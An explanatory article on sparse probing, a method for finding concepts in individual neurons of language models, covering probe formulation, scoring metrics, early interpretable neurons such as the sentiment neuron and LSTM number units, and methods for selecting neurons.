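# Sparse probing: finding concepts in individual neurons

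## What a sparse probe measures

Sparse probing is a method for finding which neurons in a neural network carry a human-recognizable concept. A researcher collects text labeled for some property, such as whether each passage is in French, runs it through a language model, and records the activations (numerical outputs) of the model's neurons. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations of at most k neurons. If the probe does well at k = 1, a single neuron is enough to tell French from other text, but if it does well only when k reaches 50, the prediction depends on many neurons together.

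Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed the method under the name sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family to allow comparisons across model sizes. Those models are small by current standards, but the method is still in use. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies k-sparse probes to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and builds its datasets largely as Gurnee and colleagues did.

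### Neurons in a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard architecture, keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in models like Pythia.

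Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector at one token, after the normalization step that precedes the MLP. In a Pythia model, neuron $j$ has the activation

$$a_j = \mathrm{GELU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's vector of input weights, $b_j$ a constant, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU returns almost exactly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and almost zero when $z$ is large and negative. In between it dips a little below zero, never further than about −0.17. The neuron then adds $a_j$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. The smallest Pythia model has 12,288 such neurons over 6 layers, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 524,288 over 32.

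Gurnee and colleagues read the activations after the GELU. Everything between that point and the residual stream is linear, so the network itself could use a weighted sum of these activations, which is not true of sums taken before the GELU. The GELU's shallow dip below zero can also carry information. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examined a class of neurons with markedly non-Gaussian activity. In Pythia 1.4B, the unusual structure was mostly where the input to the GELU was negative, whereas in OPT 1.3B, an older model whose activation function sets negative inputs to zero, it was in the positive range.

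Most current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. In the common SwiGLU version,

$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(v_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU, so the factor with $g_j$ acts as a gate. It shuts the neuron off when it is near zero and lets the other factor through, with its sign intact, when it is large. If the gate is open and $v_j \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron adds its output vector with its sign reversed. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B for which this combination of signs occurs on 67.7% of tokens. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also works this way. It raises the probability of the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth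 Gospel, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, point out that its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

A linear probe gives each neuron one weight, so its output can only rise or only fall as the neuron's activation grows. If a gated neuron responds to one thing at its positive extreme and another at its negative extreme, a probe on that neuron alone (k = 1) can detect either one but not both. A feature that drives the neuron to both extremes will appear nearly absent. Both extremes matter, since *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a recent Qwen model exert most of their downstream influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

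### Why neurons and not other coordinates

A probe restricted to k coordinates makes sense only if single coordinates might mean something. There is little reason to expect that in the residual stream, because its coordinate system is arbitrary. If we multiply everything the layers write to the stream by any invertible matrix $M$, and apply $M^{-1}$ wherever a layer reads from it, the stream's coordinates change but the model still computes the same function, leaving aside details of normalization.

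MLP neurons lack this freedom, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, and in general $\mathrm{GELU}(Mz) \neq M\,\mathrm{GELU}(z)$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such an architecture has a privileged basis. Two features that share a neuron pass through the same nonlinearity and interfere with each other, while features on separate neurons can vary independently. This gives training some incentive to align features with neurons but doesn't guarantee that it will, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

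Some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out, contrary to what the argument suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found extreme values concentrated in particular coordinates, typically 20 to 60 of the 1,280 in a layer. They then trained versions in which fixed random rotations separated the stream's coordinates from those inside the layers. These models performed just as well, and the extreme values vanished from the stream. The likely cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The special coordinates are evidently unnecessary to the model, so they give little reason to look for concepts in individual coordinates of the stream.

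### From a feature to a k-sparse probe

Researchers don't agree on how to define a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They leaned toward the last. Gurnee and colleagues use the word for a property of the input that most people would recognize. This suits probing because someone has to supply the labels, which also means a probe can find only properties that someone thought to label.

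Suppose there are $n$ labeled examples. Example $i$ has a vector $a_i$ holding the activations of all $d$ neurons in a layer, and a label $y_i$ equal to 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. A k-sparse probe is a weight vector $w$ and a constant $c$ that solve

$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+c)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_0\le k.$$

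The sum is the logistic loss, which is small when $w \cdot a_i + c$ has the same sign as the label and is far from zero. The expression $\lVert w\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero weights. The squared penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit when the two classes separate perfectly. It shrinks weights without setting them to zero, as *Gradient Hard Thresholding Pursuit for Sparsity-Constrained Optimization* (2013) notes of the same problem in general statistics, so only the constraint on the number of nonzero weights makes the probe sparse.

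At k = 1 the probe is a threshold on one neuron, and at k = d it is an ordinary linear probe that uses the whole layer. Choosing the neurons is difficult because a single layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 of them, and so about 134 million possible pairs. In practice, researchers use shortcuts.

Researchers limit a probe to a few neurons because a probe with free access to a layer can compute features that the model doesn't represent. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that represents "red" and "triangle" as two separate directions. A linear probe can add the two and appear to have found a "red triangle" feature that the model never formed. In the extreme, a probe as powerful as GPT-3 could extract nearly any property from the raw tokens. A probe that reads only one or two neurons is far less able to construct new features.

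### Reading the score

Researchers score the probe on examples it did not see in training. Write TP for the true positives, FP for the false positives and FN for the false negatives. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of positive examples it identifies, and F1 is high only when both are high. Accuracy would be misleading here. About 11% of the examples in the Pythia language datasets are positive, so a probe that never predicted "French" would be right about 89% of the time but have a recall of zero.

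In a test set of 1,000 tokens, 100 of them French, a neuron that fires only on French nouns might flag 30 tokens, all correctly. Its precision is 1, its recall 0.3 and its F1 0.46. A neuron for Romance languages might flag all 100 French tokens and another 100 in Spanish and Italian, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Low recall reduces the first F1 score and low precision reduces the second, so precision and recall are worth reading separately.

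| Precision | Recall | What it suggests about a single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | It fires on the labeled feature, as far as this dataset can tell |
| Low | High | It responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things |
| High | Low | It responds to something narrower than the label |
| Low | Low | It has little to do with the label, or carries only a small part of it |

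When Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia 6.9B for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighboring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns. Their search for verbs of all kinds turned up a neuron with high precision and low recall, which fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category. The training setup also affects precision and recall. These experiments gave the rarer positive class more weight in the loss, which favors recall over precision, so a gap between the two may partly reflect how the probe was trained.

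### The dataset fixes the question

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the concept in the label. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a feature they call "is_politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians' names, a neuron that fires on all political content, including "The Democratic Party", will separate the two groups as well as a true politician neuron would. If the negatives are random tokens instead, hardly any of them will be names of people, so a neuron that fires on people in general will also do well. To isolate politicians, researchers must include both other people and political text that names nobody in the negatives. The probe may still have found some other correlated concept that they did not anticipate.

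Randomly chosen negative examples can make a neuron look more specific than it is. One neuron scored an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations by count. The rest were section titles, which barely affected the score because they are so rare among tokens outside paper titles.

Features that belong to a whole passage pose another problem, because a probe needs one vector per example and a passage has many tokens. Researchers usually take the mean or maximum of each neuron's activation over the span. For their language probes, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over whole sequences of parliamentary proceedings. An average doesn't show which tokens activated the neuron. A neuron that fires strongly only on French nouns can have the same mean as one that fires weakly on every French word, and a probe for "French" will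 identify both. To tell them apart, the researchers later recorded the activations token by token. The sequences also share a style and a set of topics that a probe might pick up on, and recording individual tokens doesn't solve this problem.

### One meaning, several meanings, shared directions

A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The distinction depends on what counts as one feature. Gurnee and colleagues would call a neuron for knives, forks and spoons "faceted", because all three are cutlery, and a neuron for dice and poetry polysemantic. They acknowledge that the distinction is subjective. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by what it does for the rest of the network and treat the label as secondary.

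A feature has a distributed representation when it corresponds to a combination of neurons, which may range from two to most of the layer. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two ideas that this term covers. In composition, the network builds a feature from simpler ones that it represents separately. For example, it might build "living female soccer player" from three neurons that each have one meaning. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. The network can tolerate this interference if the features rarely occur together.

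Superposition among neurons makes some of them polysemantic, because the layer has more features than neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer could have exactly as many features as neurons, all perpendicular but rotated away from the neurons' axes, and every neuron would then respond to a mixture of features. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with nonlinear and compositional representations. Researchers now dispute how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of the polysemanticity that remains in modern models to neurons that branch out from one meaning into related ones.

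### Three questions

Researchers use sparse probes to learn whether a few neurons are enough to predict a feature, which neurons those are, and whether the network uses them. The score on unseen data measures only whether the feature can be read from those neurons, and only for the contrast in the dataset. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which compares neurons with the units of a transcoder (a second network trained to imitate an MLP), cautions that a sparse probe can be highly accurate even when the unit it reads does not represent the concept. The neurons a probe selects are only candidates. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe limited to one neuron (k = 1) will select one and omit the other, though the network may rely on both. A neuron can also track a feature perfectly while nothing later in the network depends on it. To test whether the network uses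 a neuron, a researcher has to intervene by setting it to zero or some other value and checking whether the model's predictions change.

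## Single interpretable neurons in early language and translation models

Researchers found meaningful neurons in language models years before anyone used the term sparse probing. The early cases come from recurrent neural networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. A recurrent network processes text one step at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In these models, a neuron is one entry of that vector, also called a unit or cell.

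Most of the networks in question were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM keeps a memory vector $c_t$ alongside the hidden state $h_t$ and updates both at step $t$ by

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $g_t$ is the proposed new content, and the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1. A unit holds its value when its forget gate $f_t$ is near 1 and its input gate $i_t$ is near 0. The gates act on each unit separately, so an LSTM's memory has a privileged basis for much the same reason that an MLP layer does.

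### Cells that track quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They then colored the text by the value of one cell at a time to look for patterns. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed with every character until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. This information helps predict the next character. For example, a closing quotation mark is likely only if a quotation is still open.

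During training, error signals reached back only 100 characters, yet the quote cell stayed on through a passage of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells develop on short passages and then generalize to longer ones. They identified the cells by eye and did not ablate them, so their evidence is that a cell's value matches a visible property of the text.

### The sentiment neuron

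Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a single unit for whether a review is favorable, a much more abstract property than quotation marks. Their model was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, an LSTM variant that learned faster in their tests. They trained it for a month to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels.

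To see what the model had learned, they ran labeled reviews through it, took the memory vector at the end of each review, and trained a logistic regression classifier on its 4,096 values. They used an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss. Unlike a squared penalty, it pushes a weight toward zero with the same strength however small the weight gets, so weights that contribute little end up at exactly zero. This makes the probe sparse, with the number of neurons depending on $\lambda$. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself.

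On full-length IMDB movie reviews, a threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The small gap shows that the other units add little to this one. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that a single unit holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment, but the other units could hold the same information without changing either accuracy.

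The intervention was more informative because it showed that the unit influences what the model writes. The researchers fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated text, and the model produced mostly favorable or mostly unfavorable reviews, respectively. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The researchers published random samples without a success rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

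Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim about where the information is. Using the published weights, they trained sentiment classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test data | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
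|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (short movie reviews) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short movie reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (full-length movie reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. The unit alone came close to the full set only on IMDB, the dataset used in the original comparison, and fell about three points short on the other three datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. Only about 2.4% of such random samples from the 4,096 units would include the sentiment neuron, so the other units must carry plenty of information about sentiment.

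They retrained the classifier after each deletion but did not change the language model. Their experiment therefore shows that a classifier can do without the unit, but not whether the model could still write a consistently angry review without it. When they trained the model again, a similar unit appeared with its sign reversed, so the unit was not an accident of one training run.

Transformers seem to handle sentiment somewhat differently. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer, sentiment is again close to one-dimensional, but the dimension does not coincide with a neuron. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a direction in the model's residual stream that carries sentiment between its components. Several neurons write to this direction, including one that seems to respond to "however" after something negative and another that responds to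 negative words after a contraction of "not".

### Two units for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used ablation instead of a classifier to find important units. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how well the model matched verbs to subjects in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the noun closest to the verb differs in number from the subject. The model was correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so chance accuracy was 50%.

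Two units stood out, 776 and 988. Ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% when the subject was plural and a singular noun came between it and the verb. Ablating unit 988 reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural. Each unit had a large effect only for subjects of that number. Lakretz and colleagues compare the units to "grandmother cells", the neuroscientists' name for cells that code for one specific thing, such as one's grandmother.

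In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", however, neither ablation lowered accuracy by as much as ten points. The researchers trained a linear classifier on all the other units and found that it could still read the subject's number, but only until the next noun, when the activity switched to that noun's number. They identified ten of these short-range units, and ablating them together did harm performance on the short sentences. The model thus stores number redundantly, and the two special units are critical only when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so ablating single units and testing only on short sentences would have revealed no important unit.

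They also explained how the two units work. Each unit's input gate opens when a subject with the grammatical number it tracks appears, and its forget gate then stays near 1 until the verb. A third unit, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb in many kinds of sentence. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally strong negative connections to their input gates, so they keep their values when other nouns come before the verb.

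*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) identified the same two units in the same model with a different method, tracing how much the subject's number influences the verb through each unit. By this measure, both units matter for both singular and plural subjects, so the names "singular unit" and "plural unit" may be too narrow.

The finding also held in Italian. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the subject was plural and the intervening noun singular, ablating fewer than four units reduced every model to chance performance. In seven models, the most important unit encoded both singular and plural, one with positive values and the other with negative values. Grammatical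 gender depended on similarly few units.

Because so few units were available, the researchers predicted that a model could not keep track of two long-distance subjects at once. As predicted, in sentences with one long-distance dependency nested inside another, the model fell below chance on the inner verb. Italian speakers made more errors there but stayed above chance. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for an account of a neuron than fitting the data that suggested the account.

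Agreement in transformers can also depend on a few neurons. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) finds that a single gated neuron, negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, accounts for most of one layer's contribution to verb number in a model from Google's Gemma family. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows agreement through the training of Pythia 1B. The model mastered the task within the first 2% of training, using a diffuse set of neurons. The set then shrank, while accuracy hardly changed. In the finished model, 18 of about 131,000 neurons, together with one attention head, are enough to carry the main signal.

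### Neurons that recur across translation models

All the searches described so far began with a property that someone had chosen or could recognize by eye. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to rank neurons without labels. They reasoned that separately trained models should learn similar things, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another model is probably important. They trained 18 LSTM translation models on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that simply reproduced the English input. Each of the three saw a different part of the data. Their simplest score for neuron $i$ of model $m$ is its highest correlation with any neuron $j$ of any other model $m'$:

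$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m)=\max_{j,\;m'\neq m}\bigl|\rho(x_i^m,\,x_j^{m'})\bigr|.$$

The absolute value matters because, as with the sentiment neuron, the same feature may appear with opposite signs in two models. A second score finds the neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these matches, which favors neurons that recur in all the models. A third measures how well all the neurons of another model together can predict the neuron. A fourth method, SVCCA, ranks directions shared between two models, each of which may mix many neurons.

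Ablation supported the rankings. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. But removing five of the top SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points, so the information most important for translation was more concentrated in certain combinations of neurons than in single ones.

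Many top-ranked neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. Others responded to month names or to text inside parentheses, and one was active on numbers only at the beginning of a sentence, where they usually mark list items. Ranking neurons without labels has the advantage of finding properties like this last one, which few people would have thought to label. But Bau and colleagues couldn't tell from a high rank what a neuron meant, so they still had to inspect activations or use labels afterwards.

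They also used labels to choose neurons for their last experiment, in which they tried to change the tense, number or gender of a translated word. They selected the encoder neurons that best predicted that property in the Spanish translation, set them to new values at the relevant English word, and checked whether the corresponding Spanish word changed as intended.

| Change | Neurons set | Best success rate |
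|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Grammatical number | 5 | 37% |
| Grammatical gender | 5 | 21% |

When the researchers tried to change present tense to past, 42% of the words came out with no tense at all, so the intervention often erased the property without replacing it. Strong settings could also ruin the translation. As they pushed a number neuron further, "the interested parties" went from a correct Spanish plural to a correct singular and then to "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless. Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense, but setting more neurons did not help. Another possible explanation is that the model also takes number and gender from neighboring words, which the intervention did not change.

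### How common such neurons are

These cases showed that single units in a network trained only to predict or translate text can represent concepts people recognize, and that changing such a unit can change the output in the expected direction. In 2017, OpenAI also suggested that the sentiment neuron reflected a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. The evidence could not support this claim because each search examined hundreds or thousands of units and reported the most striking ones. Such a search will find impressive examples whether they make up half of the network or a tenth of a percent.

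Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, later applied the cross-model correlation idea to transformers, using sets of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They took each neuron's correlation with its best match in another model, subtracted the correlation it reached with random mixtures of that model's neurons, and counted the neuron as universal if more than 0.5 remained. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4.2% in the small one. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. The threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and a neuron without a counterpart may still have a clear meaning, so these percentages are not estimates of how many neurons are interpretable.

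The early work was equally selective about concepts. Sentiment matters in nearly every product review, and grammatical number matters in nearly every English sentence with a present-tense verb, so a network benefits from representing both cleanly. Testing whether rarer or less useful concepts also get their own neurons requires a long list of concepts chosen in advance, a systematic way to pick the best neurons for each, and a record of the concepts for which no small set of neurons is enough.

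## How to choose k neurons out of thousands

A layer with $d$ neurons has $\binom{d}{k}$ subsets of size $k$, and a k-sparse probe should use the most predictive one. For k = 1, this subset is easy to find by fitting a one-neuron probe to every neuron and keeping the best. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses this procedure on models of tabular data and notes that it gives the same answer as an optimization solver with less computation. The number of subsets grows rapidly for larger k. A layer of Pythia 6.9B has about $7\times10^{11}$ sets of three neurons and about $10^{29}$ sets of eight. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

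Most researchers give each neuron a score, take the k neurons with the highest scores, and train a new logistic probe on those alone. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score and in whether they account for two neurons carrying the same information.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on positive and on negative examples. If $P$ and $N$ are the sets of positive and negative examples and $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$, then

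$$s_j=\left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}a_{ij}-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}a_{ij}\right|.$$

The absolute value keeps neurons that go quiet when the feature is present. The score needs one pass through the data and no training.

Its main weakness is that it scores each neuron separately, so it can pick neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose there are eight tokens, four of them positive, and three neurons whose activations are always 0 or 1. Neurons A and B both fire only on positives 1 to 3, and neuron C fires only on positive 4. The scores are 0.75 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, so for k = 2 the method picks A and B. Together they miss positive 4, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.857. A and C would have found all four positives, for an F1 of 1. Any score computed from one neuron at a time has this problem, because A and B have identical activations and so must receive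 identical scores.

The right choice also depends on how the probe combines its neurons. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They rank latents by their individual F1 scores and count a concept as present only when all the selected latents fire. Since A and C never fire together, they would detect nothing under that rule, and A and B would be the better pair.

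Mean difference also depends on scale. A noisy neuron with large activations can outscore a neuron that separates the classes cleanly over a narrow range. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing by the variation within each class. For two classes it is

$$F_j=\frac{|P|\,|N|}{|P|+|N|}\cdot\frac{s_j^2}{v_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the pooled variance of neuron $j$ within the classes. Other scores ignore scale entirely and use only the order of the examples. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts sentences by a neuron's value before the nonlinearity and computes average precision: at each positive sentence, one takes the share of positives among the sentences ranked at least that high, and then averages these shares.

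Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(a_j;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid a_j),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It can detect relationships that a difference of means cannot. Suppose a gated neuron has the value 3 on half of the positives, −3 on the other half, and 0 on every negative. Its mean difference is zero, but its activation determines the label completely. With equally many positives and negatives, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. A linear probe on this neuron alone can still detect only one of the two groups of positives.

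*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* splits each such neuron by sign into two units, then ranks the units by absolute mean difference. In the example, each half then scores 1.5, and a probe on both halves detects every positive case. The paper applies this procedure to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 113 classification tasks, with k from 1 to 32.

Mutual information is harder to estimate than a mean because activations are continuous and a sample rarely contains the same value twice. Gurnee and colleagues used an approximation based on each example's nearest neighbors, which took about 100 times as long as mean difference. A version that takes less compute considers only whether a unit fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects SAE latents this way and repeats the selection inside every fold of its cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and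 tests on the rest. Selecting latents once on all the data would have let the test examples influence the choice and inflated the scores. In the example of the three neurons, A and B have 0.55 bits of mutual information each and C has only 0.14, so this method selects A and B, as mean difference does.

Counting how often a neuron fires is also problematic in gated models, where zero is not a natural boundary between on and off. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead identifies neurons whose activation distributions in different languages overlap very little. A neuron whose activation is always positive but much higher in French than in other languages would meet this criterion, but a method that counts only activations above zero could miss it.

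### Ranking by the weights of a full probe

A probe trained on all the neurons at once can take redundancy into account, and its weights can serve as scores. Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron with an L1-penalized classifier of this kind. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed the approach into a general method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis. For each word $i$ they record the activation vector $z_i$ and the label $l_i$, such as a part of speech, and train a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ to minimize

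$$-\sum_i\log P_\theta(l_i\mid z_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

Using both penalties together is called an elastic net. The L1 term keeps the weights sparse, while the squared term spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B are identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 from them. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda_1$ however the weight is split, so an L1 probe may keep either neuron and drop the other. The squared penalty is $4\lambda_2$ if one neuron has all the weight but only $2\lambda_2$ if each has half, so an elastic net keeps both.

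To turn weights into a ranking, Dalvi and colleagues sort the neurons for each label by absolute weight and take the top ones that together make up a small percentage of the label's total. They then raise the percentage step by step, adding newly included neurons to the end of the ranking, so the most important neurons for every label come first.

They tested the method on the hidden states of LSTM translation and language models. For English parts of speech in a translation model, a classifier using all neurons was 93.5% accurate. When they set all but the top 10% of neurons to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%. Keeping only the bottom 10% gave 15.8%, so the ranking identifies the neurons that this classifier relies on. But when they trained a new classifier on each group, the top 10% reached 89.1% and the bottom 10% reached 80.6%, so the low-ranked neurons also carry much of the information.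 Both figures are below the 91.6% accuracy of giving every word its most frequent tag, which makes it hard to tell how much the neurons encode beyond the identity of the word.

Dalvi and colleagues also counted the neurons that make up a quarter of a label's total weight. The count was several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for the full stop at the end of a sentence, and only a couple for the names of months. These counts depend on the penalties, because a stronger squared penalty spreads the weight over more neurons. They set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to $10^{-5}$, which gave 93.4% accuracy on English parts of speech, compared with 94.0% with no penalty.

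The penalty can also change the ranking. In the example of neurons A, B and C, a probe with a very weak squared penalty gives C about twice the weight of A or B, because A and B split the weight that positives 1 to 3 require. The top two neurons are then C and one of the others, which is correct. With a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to the differences in class means, which are in the ratio 3:3:1, so the top two are A and B again.

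A neuron's weight also depends on the scale of its activations, since a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. To correct for this, researchers can rescale all neurons to the same variance before training, or rank neurons by SHAP values, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* does for comparison. For a linear probe, a neuron's SHAP value on one example is its weight times (its activation minus its average activation), so the scale cancels out.

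The selected set can change from one sample of data to the next. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used L1 probes on BERT, an older transformer, to separate human writing from AI-generated text. They searched 9,216 coordinates of its hidden states, not its MLP neurons. They repeated the selection 15 times and measured the Jaccard overlap between the chosen sets, which is the number of coordinates two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For text by GPT-4, the average overlap was 0.43 with 1,000 examples and 0.75 with 7,500. Part of that increase is probably because larger samples from a limited pool share more examples. With 7,500 examples and a penalty ten times weaker, the overlap dropped to 0.54.

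### Adding one dimension at a time

A greedy search accounts for redundancy. It first picks the best single neuron, then the neuron that helps most in combination with it, and so on. In the example it would take A or B first and then C, because whichever of A and B is left adds nothing. The search takes a lot of compute because every candidate at every step needs its own probe. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, calculate that choosing 50 of the 768 dimensions of a BERT layer would require training about 38,400 probes for a single grammatical property.

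Their solution is a probe that needs fitting only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present tense, they model the activation vectors as a multivariate Gaussian with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. A Gaussian over all the dimensions immediately gives the Gaussian over any subset $S$: one keeps the entries of $\mu_v$ that belong to $S$ and the matching rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$. The probe for the subset is then

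$$p(v\mid h_S)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(h_S;\mu_{v,S},\Sigma_{v,S})}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal N(h_S;\mu_{v',S},\Sigma_{v',S})},$$

where $h_S$ contains the activations in $S$ and $p(v)$ is the frequency of the value. At each step, the researchers add the dimension that gives the correct labels the highest log-likelihood on separate validation data. Because each value has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between classes can be curved, so this probe is more flexible than a linear one.

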